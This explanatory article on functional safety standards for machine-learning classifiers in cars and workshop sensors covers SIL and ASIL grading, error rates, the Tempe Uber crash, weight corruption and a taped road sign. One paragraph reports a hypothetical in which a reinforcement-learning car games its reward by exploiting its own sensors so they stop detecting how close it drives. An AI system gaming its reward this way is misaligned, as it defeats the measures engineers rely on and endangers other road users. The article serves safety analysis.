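# Functional safety of machine learning in automated vehicles and connected devices

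## What functional safety means, and where a classifier enters

Functional safety is the part of a product's safety that depends on its electrical, electronic and software systems working correctly, or failing in a harmless way. For example, a thermal sensor that cuts power to an electric motor before the windings overheat provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation on the same windings protects people from the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to anything. Both examples come from *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), an introduction by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) to IEC 61508, its general functional safety standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted that standard for road vehicles as ISO 26262.

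Both standards were developed around components whose behaviour an engineer specifies in advance, such as a valve that opens when the pressure passes a set value. Many newer products leave part of a safety decision to a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort inputs into categories. Nobody specifies in advance what the classifier should do with each possible input.

One such product is a car with a pedestrian detector. A camera films the road, a classifier reports any person in the picture, and the car makes an emergency stop if a reported person is in its path. Another is a battery-powered connected sensor above a workshop saw. The sensor is an edge device, which means it runs its classifier on its own small processor. When the classifier recognises a person inside the danger zone, the sensor sends a wireless command that stops the saw.

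### Hazards, demands and dangerous failures

A hazard is a condition of the product that can lead to injury, such as a car failing to brake for a person or a blade turning while someone's hand is within reach. Risk combines how often the harm occurs with how severe it is. IEC (2022), in an overview of the standard, gives the example of an accident that would kill one person about every 10 years without protection. Protection that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 lengthens the interval to about 800 years without making the accident less deadly.

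A function whose purpose is to prevent or reduce harm in this way is a safety function, and each occasion that calls for it, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a worker leaning over the saw, is a demand. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to act, or makes it act harmfully. A saw that stops when nobody is in danger only interrupts work for a minute, but a car that brakes hard when nobody is in its way may be hit from behind. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) works through an example from ISO 21448, a companion standard to ISO 26262, that treats unintended braking after a false detection as a hazard. The emergency brake must not cause unintended braking more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions, which is a strict limit because not every unintended braking ends in a collision.

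The two products differ in their safe states. A safe state is an operating mode without unreasonable risk, which may be normal operation, reduced operation or "off". Switching off is an easy safe state for the saw, but a car in moving traffic has no equally easy one, so its designers cannot have it stop whenever there is doubt.

IEC's introduction illustrates a complete safety requirement with a machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Lifting the cover opens a circuit, which cuts the motor and applies a brake. The hazard analysis might conclude that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 mm, and that the blade must stop within 1 second. This specifies what the safety function does. A separate risk assessment determines how dependable the function must be, based on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it, and whether workers lift the cover many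 times a day or less than once a month. Everything from the sensor to the brake counts towards that dependability, including any critical action by a human operator. For the workshop sensor, this includes the lens, the classifier, the battery, the radio link, the relay and the saw's own brake.

### Random and systematic failure

A random hardware failure occurs when a part wears out, such as when a relay contact welds shut or a memory cell dies. No one can predict when a particular relay will fail, but observing enough identical relays gives a failure rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or data, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work of the International Labour Organization, makes the same distinction between wear and tear that strikes at random times and errors that people make when they specify and design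 a system. Running a second copy of a program as backup does not protect against a faulty line of code, because every copy fails on the same input.

Designers in the 1970s concentrated on random failures, but other causes became more important as systems grew more complex. In a study reproduced by the IEC, the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator, examined 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical and petroleum plants and in machinery. It traced the primary cause to specification in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, installation and commissioning in 6%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and changes after commissioning in 20%. About two thirds of the failures therefore originated before the system entered service. Each incident accounts for about three percentage points, so the exact shares mean little, but specification leads the other causes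 by enough that this matters little to the overall finding.

### From hazard to test

Safety engineers work in a fixed order. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), written for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, applies it step by step to a system that keeps a car in its lane. Engineers first define the system and its boundary. They then search for hazards, rate each one, and turn it into a safety goal, a top-level requirement that inherits the hazard's rating. They derive requirements for the components from the goals, and tests from those requirements.

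To find hazards, analysts go through a list of guide words for each function and ask what would happen to the vehicle if it failed in that way. Brewer and colleagues used seven: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested, and locked. For emergency braking, "loss of function" means the car drives into a pedestrian, "less than intended" means it brakes too weakly, and "not requested" means it brakes on an empty road.

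The same malfunction can be tolerable in one situation and deadly in another, so analysts also list the situations in which it might occur. Brewer and colleagues considered 201 situations for conventional hydraulic brakes. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), which analyzes driverless vehicles in a depot, covers only four. It combines two speed ranges, below 10 mph and from 10 to 25 mph, with two kinds of site, one where pedestrian access is restricted and one where people may walk anywhere, and rates eight hazards under those conditions.

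A safety goal states an objective without specifying the technology used to meet it. For example, "The car shall brake in time for a person in its path" does not mention a camera or a classifier. The classifier enters at the next step, when engineers allocate the goal to components and someone must specify what the detector has to achieve.

The last steps are verification, which checks that the engineers built the system to its specification, and validation, which checks that the specified system serves its safety purpose. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds maintenance and monitoring to these steps, because a system that met its requirements at release can later drift from them.

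### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most dependable. A SIL applies to a safety function, not to a component or a whole product. Each level has a range of permitted failure, which the standard expresses in two ways.

| SIL | Average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
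|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 to 100,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 to 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | 100 to 1,000 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | 10 to 100 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |

The bands per demand and the risk reduction factors stand in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from an industry group. The software company itemis gives the same bands together with the hourly ones, and the upper limits agree with those in Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*. The risk reduction factor is simply the inverse of the probability of failure. (The factor of 80 in IEC's example therefore belongs to SIL 1, although a caption beside it puts it in SIL 2.)

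The applicable column depends on how often people need the function. The component maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts the dividing line at one demand a year. Up to that frequency, engineers use the probability of dangerous failure per demand, and above it they use the rate per hour. The choice can change a function's SIL. A function that fails dangerously on one demand in 1,000 would be in the SIL 2 band if demands were rare. If demands came twice a day, as they easily might at a workshop saw, it would fail dangerously about once in 500 days, or $8 \times 10^{-5}$ times per hour. That is eight times the upper limit of SIL 1, so the function would not qualify for any SIL.

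Engineers calculate these figures from the failure rates of parts. The 61508 Association works through the example of an overpressure protection system with three pressure sensors, duplicated electronics and two valves. Its average probability of failure is $1.29 \times 10^{-3}$ per demand, which reduces risk by a factor of 777. The valves account for most of the failure probability. More pessimistic assumptions about shared causes of failure, and about how much an annual test reveals, lower the factor to 295. Both results lie in SIL 2. The formula uses hardware failure rates, repair times, test intervals, the fraction of failures that affect redundant parts together, and the fraction of hidden failures that a test reveals, but it has no term for errors in the specification.

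For systematic failures, a higher SIL instead requires more rigorous specification, design, review and testing, on the expectation that fewer mistakes will survive. Lohn, quoting the aviation software standard DO-178C, notes that the likelihood of a software error cannot be quantified in the way that random hardware failure can. He concedes that treating integrity levels simply as tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice, but he does so to give AI developers an order of magnitude to aim for.

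### Automotive safety integrity levels

Vehicle engineers use a different grading, the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. It combines three judgements about a hazard:

- Severity, from S1 (light and moderate injuries) through S2 (severe, survival probable) to S3 (life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal).
- Exposure, from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability), which measures how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
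- Controllability, from C1 (simply controllable) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable), which measures whether the driver or anyone else involved can still avert the harm.

Classes S0, E0 and C0 also exist for hazards that injure nobody, situations too improbable to consider, and malfunctions that people can generally control. The rating reflects how bad a failure would be, and so determines how hard the engineers must work to prevent it. It does not depend on how likely the component is to fail.

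| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

QM stands for quality management, meaning that ordinary good practice is enough. The table assigns D when the three class numbers add up to 10, C when they add up to 9, B for 8, A for 7, and QM for anything lower.

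The hazard "the car does not brake for a person in its path" can receive different ratings with the same detector, depending on how the car is used. A car at town speed can kill a pedestrian, so severity is S3. If the analysts judge that the car meets such situations with medium probability, exposure is E3. If an attentive driver holds the wheel and normally brakes in time without help, controllability is C2, and the combination gives ASIL B. Without an attentive driver, controllability becomes C3, which gives ASIL C. If the same car is used as a driverless taxi in a crowded city centre, exposure rises to E4 and the rating is ASIL D.

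Brewer and colleagues found that the main weakness of such ratings was their reliance on the driver's response. In simulator studies they cite, people who had spent less than an hour in automated driving took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than in manual driving. At 50 km/h a car covers 11 to 21 metres in that time. Brewer's team therefore gave two ratings to cars that steer and brake while the driver is supposed to be supervising, one for an engaged driver and one for a disengaged driver. For the two highest levels of automation, where a car may have no steering wheel or pedals, they found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 and assumed C3 throughout.

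Lohn lists unintended airbag deployment and some kinds of unwanted braking or self-steering as examples of ASIL D, failed brake lights as an example of B, and the loss of both rear lights as an example of A. He also gives approximate hourly failure rates of $10^{-8}$ for D, $10^{-7}$ for C and B, and $10^{-6}$ for A.

### What a classifier does

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label with a score, such as "person, 0.83". A detector also returns a box marking where the object is in the picture. The rest of the system acts when the score exceeds a threshold that the developers choose.

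*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a system similar to the braking car, a pedestrian emergency brake called SMIRK that runs in a driving simulator. Its code and safety argument are public. Its detector, from the YOLO family, divides each image into a grid. Each cell proposes boxes with confidence scores, and the algorithm discards redundant boxes and returns the rest, each with a class.

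The network learns this from a training set. For photographs of real scenes, people draw a box around every object in every image and label it. The training program runs the network on the images, compares its output with the labels, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference, repeating this many times. The network can come to rely on any pattern that reduces the difference, even one outside the object itself. The National Academies report mentions a classifier that told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. Missing boxes and wrong labels also harm training, because the network has no other source for what a person looks like.

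Developers test how well a trained network works by running it on a test set, which consists of images they held back from training. Borg and colleagues kept three separate collections: development data to train the network, internal test data to check it along the way, and verification data that had no influence on training. The third is needed because developers who check many versions against the same images and keep the best one end up with a version that suits those images in particular.

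### Accuracy, misses and false alarms

In this invented example, the pedestrian detector is tested on 10,000 images, 500 of which show a person, with the following results.

| | Classifier reports a person | Classifier reports nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Person present | 490 | 10 |
| Nobody present | 95 | 9,405 |

Accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier gets right. The miss rate is the share of images that contain a person where the classifier reports none, and the false alarm rate is the share of images that contain no person where it reports one.

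$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{490 + 9{,}405}{10{,}000} = 98.95\%$$

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{10}{490 + 10} = 2\% \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{95}{95 + 9{,}405} = 1\%$$

Developers usually advertise accuracy, but it is the least useful of the three figures for safety. A program that answered "nobody" to every image would score 95% on this test set and miss every pedestrian. *The Safety Risks of AI-Driven Solutions in Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Mirzarazi, Danishvar and Mousavi, 2024) therefore recommends judging a classifier for driver assistance by separate counts of each kind of right and wrong answer.

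Developers can usually trade one error for the other. With a lower threshold, the detector reports more doubtful shapes as people, so misses fall and false alarms rise. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports both error rates for a braking monitor, rather than an image classifier. In simulated crossings, the monitor commanded braking in 26,276 of 34,663 collisions that braking could have avoided, a miss rate of 24%. It braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials, or 1.1%. The designers chose that balance deliberately for a last-resort brake behind a main system that should handle most crossings first, but it would be indefensible if the monitor were a pedestrian's only protection. When the vehicle ahead braked, the monitor missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. The false alarm rate in that series was 22%, which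 means little without the counts, because there were only 4 false alarms in 18 trials.

All these rates describe the test set, and what matters is the road. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, define the true accuracy of a model as its average over every image that it could ever receive in its task:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of such images, and $p_i$ is 1 if the model classifies image $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. They note that one can weight the average towards images that occur more often or whose misclassification would do more harm. They also cite a conservative estimate that a camera could take at least $10^{400}$ different pictures of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. Nobody can compute the average over that many images, so a test result is always an estimate from a sample.

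### The classifier among the other components

Lohn compared the error rates of the best general image classifiers of 2020 directly with the SIL table. These classifiers erred more than once in 100 images even with five guesses per image, which is SIL 1 at best on the per-demand scale. The gap is much wider on the hourly scale. A classifier that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail no more than once in 1,000 hours, which is still 100 times too often for SIL 1. The comparison is a fair warning about orders of magnitude, but it counts each image as a demand. A pedestrian detector sees the same person in dozens of successive images, and one wrong answer among them need not delay the brake. However, these images are similar, so an error in one often recurs in the next.

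A classifier's miss is a systematic failure because it tends to recur. A trained network normally gives the same answer when shown the same picture twice, and so does every other car with the same software. The usual remedy for a systematic failure is to find the mistake and correct it, but that is hard to apply to a classifier. The cover switch on IEC's blade machine can be specified in one sentence. According to the National Academies report, nobody knows how to specify in terms of pixels that an image contains a car, so the data have to serve as the specification, and they are always incomplete.

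Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, met this problem while preparing BMW's first car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching the road. Their example is a requirement that the car detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre along the road. No current perception system meets this requirement every time, and intensive testing will always find violations. In their reading, ISO 26262 depends on resolving every identified error and allows some failures to remain only if they are caused by random hardware failure.

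ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Its part on hazard analysis, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. The standard therefore covers a case in which a camera's power supply fails and the car hits a pedestrian. If the camera, processor and software all work as designed but the classifier mistakes a person in a dark coat for a shadow, nothing has malfunctioned in the standard's sense. That case belongs to the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448.

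## How a classifier can cause harm by fault, by inadequacy or by attack

A classifier that mistakes a person in a dark coat for a shadow has a functional insufficiency, a limit of specification or performance that causes harm even though nothing has broken. ISO 21448 covers such limits, and ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A third cause of harm is deliberate manipulation, such as an intruder altering a pedestrian detector's software so that it ignores people. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, covers such attacks.

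It matters whether harm comes from a fault, an inadequacy or an attack because each needs a different remedy. A backup power supply will not help a classifier recognise dark coats. More photographs of dark coats might, but they will not stop an intruder who can rewrite the software.

### Why a missed pedestrian need not be a malfunction

A malfunction is a departure from specified behaviour, and "systematic" describes how an error recurs. A faulty line of code is both a malfunction and systematic. A missed pedestrian is usually systematic, because the network gives the same answer each time it receives the same picture. It need not be a malfunction, because nobody specified what the network should return for that picture, and the processor correctly carried out every calculation with the network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

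Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, also distinguishes software errors, such as division by zero, from errors caused by missing training data or a change in the surroundings. The established methods for preventing software errors suit the programs that train and run a network, but they do little about errors of the other kind. ISO 21448 suits those better because it deals with triggering conditions, the features of a situation that expose an insufficiency. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to manage alone.

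On the road, systematic misses can look random, because the car hardly ever meets exactly the same picture twice. Burton therefore defines acceptable safety as a condition on the inputs that the system will meet:

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\text{ and }G(i)} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \ge AC$$

Here $P(i)$ is the probability of input $i$ in actual use. $A(i)$ means that the input meets the assumptions about operating conditions, $G(i)$ means that the system's response to it keeps the safety guarantee, and $AC$ is the smallest acceptable share of such responses.

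Suppose a detector misses everyone under an open umbrella and nobody else. It meets its guarantee for 99.9% of pedestrians in a dry city, where 1 in 1,000 carries an open umbrella, but for only 98% in a rainy city, where 1 in 50 does. With an acceptance criterion of 0.99, the same network passes in the dry city and fails in the rainy one. Burton adds that nobody can know $P$ perfectly for automated driving, so any failure rate is an approximation.

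ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (SOTIF) cover different causes of hazards, so a low rating under ISO 26262 does not rule out a SOTIF hazard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways. If its perception software wrongly accepts a road as suitable, drivers may let go where they still need to steer. The authors, who work for the chipmaker Qualcomm, gave unintended activation a low rating, QM, under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible for the car. Their SOTIF analysis rated the same feature S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, which they say is enough for ISO 21448 to require further assessment of the remaining risk. They assumed that this risk was too high, so the example shows how an ISO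 26262 analysis can miss a hazard but not how often that happens.

### Where ISO 26262 does not fit learned components

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) found five areas of the standard's 2011 edition where a learned component needs different treatment from ordinary software: the definition of hazards, the analysis of faults, the use of training sets, the level at which learning is used in the design, and the required software techniques.

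ISO 26262 recognises only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues object that, even without a malfunction, a driver whose car steers well may stop monitoring it or gradually lose the skill to take over. They doubt that "misuse" adequately describes this, since the automation changes how people behave, and they recommend a broader definition of hazard. They also consider reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A car that loses reward for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer detect how close it is. This would be a new kind of hazard, but the existing rules could deal with it because engineers could trace it to a fault in the reward.

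Faults in a network's layout, learning algorithm or training set have no counterpart in ordinary software, and Salay and colleagues want the standard to require tools that find them. But a faulty network fails the way most ordinary programs do, by giving a wrong output for some input, so they see no need for a new kind of failure analysis.

The lack of a specification is a deeper problem. ISO 26262 organises development as a V. Engineers refine requirements into more detailed ones down the left side, checking each refinement against the level above, and test the results up the right side. A training set interrupts this refinement because it gives examples of the required behaviour and leaves all other cases unspecified. Engineers can still trace the requirement "identify pedestrians" to a hazard, specify what data to collect, and check the collection against that specification.

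Salay and colleagues suggest that defining human categories such as "pedestrian" may always require examples as well as rules, in which case machine learning may be the only practical way to build a component that recognises them. They still see a use for partial rules, such as a rule that pedestrians are less than 9 feet tall, which can remove some false alarms but cannot recover a person the detector missed. They think better training data alone is unlikely ever to reduce errors enough for high ASILs. One of their remedies is to run several pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, and to treat disagreement between them as a warning.

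A related difficulty arises with end-to-end designs, in which a single trained network turns camera images directly into steering commands, without separate components for finding the lane and planning a path. ISO 26262 relies on small components that assessors can understand one at a time. Any similar structure inside an end-to-end network emerges during training and can change arbitrarily when developers retrain the network on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues therefore advise against encouraging such designs. They argue that these systems are harder to assess, but give no evidence that the systems drive worse.

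The standard also lists 75 software techniques, 34 of which apply to individual components. Salay and colleagues judged that about 40% of these have no meaning for a learned component, such as the rule against using the same variable name for several purposes. Testing at boundary values still works because the tester does not need to look inside the component. Fault injection also works, with engineers breaking connections or changing weights to see what happens. A walkthrough, in which people read through a program together, would need adapting because nobody can read a neural network that way.

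In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) calculated how much verification and testing remains when developers lack a specification or cannot interpret the implementation. They gave a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one and averaged the results over the four ASILs.

| | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
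|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but no interpretable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects pedestrians has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable implementation, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can apply to it. These figures rest on two researchers' judgement of each method, but they explain why developers of learned components rely so heavily on tests. ISO later published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, to address such gaps.

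### From root cause to hazard

Burton's causal model adapts an established method for tracing failures in computer systems. It separates five steps, which a person in a dark coat can illustrate:

1. A cause arises during development. The training set contains few people in dark clothing at night.
2. The cause leaves an insufficiency in the model. The network recognises people mainly by their contrast with the background.
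3. A triggering condition exposes the insufficiency. A person in a dark coat steps out in front of an unlit hedge.
4. The model makes an error. It reports nobody.
5. The system fails because no later stage compensates for the error. The car does not brake, and the person is in danger.

Under this model, a system can remain safe even when its network makes errors. In Burton's example of a requirement, a pedestrian detector must find each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of $N$ images, accurately enough to avoid a collision. The detector therefore doesn't have to be correct on every image. Engineers choose $N$ and the permitted deviations for each application. Later processing can filter out isolated errors, but errors in many consecutive images are harder to catch. Misses are also harder to catch than false alarms, because a false alarm gives the later stages an object to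 check.

An excerpt from Burton's analysis of pedestrian detection links errors to causes and remedies:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Remedy in development | Remedy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | Poor generalisation to new inputs | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence scores | Uncalibrated scores | Recalibration of the scores | None |
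| False alarm | Poor generalisation to new inputs | Change in the operating conditions | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

If a cell is empty because nothing can catch an error during use, developers have to make that error rarer before release. The method is weakest at its first step, the causal analysis, because engineers often cannot tell why a network made a particular error. Burton acknowledges that this lack of explainability can limit the analysis.

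### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel. The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

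The driving system classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The class determined the object's presumed goal. For example, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier factual report from the same investigation, the system would expect an object in a traffic lane that was newly classified as a bicycle to continue along that lane. The system predicted a path from the goal and the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as stationary.

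| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
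| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the lanes throughout. After most changes of class, the system had no earlier positions to work out her movement from, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept the same class long enough to build up a new history, it used her presumed goal to predict that she would travel along the left lane. The system could predict that someone away from a crosswalk would cross in front of the car, but only while it continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, which it never did with her.

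When the system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software also capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum deceleration, longer than the time left before impact. If a collision was unavoidable within these limits, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could to soften the impact. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

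The one-second delay mattered less than the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the recognition of danger. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking within the system's limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph. The car could have stopped from its cruising speed within those limits in about 42 metres. It was roughly 50 metres away when it first classified her as a bicycle, so a correct prediction at that moment could have prevented the collision.

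Several safeguards that could have compensated for the wrong prediction were missing. Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever it took control, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The real system might have done worse, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the speed range for which Volvo designed its pedestrian braking.

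The remaining safeguard was the operator, who looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars several months earlier and rarely reviewed the video of operators at work. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it named were Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Salay and colleagues had described this kind of hazard a year earlier, in which people stop monitoring a machine that usually works.

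The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the NTSB described no manipulation. The technical side of the collision was therefore mainly a functional insufficiency. The unstable classification was an insufficiency of performance, and the rule that discarded earlier positions was an insufficiency of specification. If Uber's specification had required the software to keep those positions, discarding them would have been a software fault covered by ISO 26262. The same behaviour can thus fall under either standard, depending on what the developers specified.

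The Tempe crash also shows that listing a classifier's wrong outputs one by one can understate a problem. In Burton's model, later stages are meant to compensate for the classifier's errors, but here the path predictor made them worse, because every change of class erased information that was still correct. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, a safety engineer argues that a proper search for hazards would have exposed the unsuitable object categories. The situation was certainly foreseeable, since operators told NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

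After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and to consider that a pedestrian might be crossing away from a crosswalk. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking active. In Uber's own simulation of the collision, the revised software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

### A corrupted weight and a defaced sign

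If a memory cell in the car fails and changes one bit of one of the detector's weights, the effect depends on which bit it is. For a weight of 0.5 stored as a standard 32-bit number, changing the last bit alters the weight by about 0.00000006, which will almost never matter. Changing the highest bit of the exponent turns the weight into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, which can make the network's output meaningless.

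This is a random hardware failure, and functional safety covers it even though the damage appears in a learned component. Salay and colleagues treat a neuron whose connections change at random as a conventional fault in the platform that runs the network, and Burton assigns faults in the execution platform to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. The usual remedies also work. A checksum, a short number computed from all the stored weights, detects most accidental changes, and the car can then reload a clean copy. It cannot detect a functional insufficiency, because a badly trained network has exactly the weights its developers released.

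The same altered weight can have other origins. If the file was corrupted at the factory before the developers copied it to every car, the failure is systematic and a backup copy contains the same error. If an intruder changed the weight, the failure is also a cybersecurity problem. A simple checksum is then poor protection, because an intruder who can rewrite the weights may be able to rewrite the checksum too.

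A defaced road sign is harder to assign to just one of these categories. Suppose someone puts tape on a 30 mph sign so that the car's classifier reads it as 80. The act is deliberate, so it is a cybersecurity matter, but the attacker has not tampered with the car, and every component works as designed. The car misreads the sign because its classifier has a functional insufficiency, and the tape is the triggering condition. Mud or snow could expose the same weakness. Burton treats both natural disturbances and intentional manipulation as sources of the same problem, a lack of robustness.

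An attacker's intention changes the risk calculation. If a classifier misreads only one pattern of dirt in a million, engineers can argue that cars will rarely meet it. But an attacker can search for that pattern and put it on a sign beside a busy road, so its natural frequency no longer limits the risk. Developers therefore assess adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs chosen to cause errors, separately from robustness to weather or sensor noise. Some defences work against both attacks and natural errors. Comparing each sign with the speed limit in a stored map would catch many misreadings of either kind, although it could also lead the car to reject a genuine temporary limit at roadworks.

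## Why safety standards matter for learned models, and what they now require

Standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are voluntary and bind a manufacturer only where a law or contract refers to them. A car maker could in principle test its pedestrian detector using its own methods and show nobody the results.

Supporters of a shared standard argue that people who depend on a learned model cannot inspect it, that one defect goes into every unit sold, that developers gain from early release, and that a common method lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Critics reply that compliance does not make a product safe, that the documents are expensive and slow to appear, and that rules about process suit learned models badly.

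### The case for standards and the objections to it

A pedestrian cannot examine the detector in an approaching car, and even its developers have limited ways to verify it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes most learned models as too opaque for engineers to confirm by inspection or formal proof that they meet a safety requirement. According to the National Academies report, proofs exist for a few narrow kinds of disturbance but do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing. They choose the tests and hold the results. A standard that requires them to document requirements, data and results in a known form gives an assessor records to examine in place of the model.

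The objection about process is strongest for ISO 26262, because so many of its methods assume a specification or readable code. The National Academies report accepts this objection and recommends changing the process. In its scenario-driven approach, engineers divide the operating conditions into a catalogue of situations, such as turning right across a crosswalk or merging onto an expressway, and set the data and accuracy required for each. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which favours common situations. If one training image in 1,000 shows a person lying in the road, a network that misses every such image loses only 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy, but under the scenario approach it fails the requirement for that situation. The catalogue can't be complete for public roads, though, because the report expects cars to keep meeting things that nobody listed.

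The number of copies matters because a situation that is rare for one car is frequent across a large fleet. Suppose the detector fails in a situation that each car encounters, on average, once in ten years of driving. A test fleet of 50 cars encounters it about five times a year, while 100,000 customers' cars encounter it about 27 times a day. A corrected version can also reach every car, but only after the defect has been discovered, which is a strong reason to look for defects before release.

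According to the National Academies report, the validity of a learned component rests on assumptions about unfamiliar inputs that nobody can check before deployment. A developer can therefore follow every step of a standard and still release a dangerous model. If the whole industry uses the same method, every manufacturer could have the same blind spot. A certificate of compliance does not prove safety, as critics argue, but a developer who never wrote down what a component must achieve has even less basis for claiming that it is safe.

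The cost of data gives developers a reason to accept a higher error rate. Engineers can estimate how much data an accuracy target requires from a learning curve, which plots a model's accuracy against the amount of training data. Suppose a detector errs on 4% of images after training on 10,000, and each tenfold increase in data halves that rate. Reaching 0.1% would take about 2 billion images. The National Academies report treats the accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the error rate, and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the system. The developer pays for the data, but other people bear part of the harm from errors. Lawsuits and recalls give developers a reason to reduce errors, but they come after the injury. As a remedy, the report proposes a separate verification team that writes its own data requirements and collects its own data.

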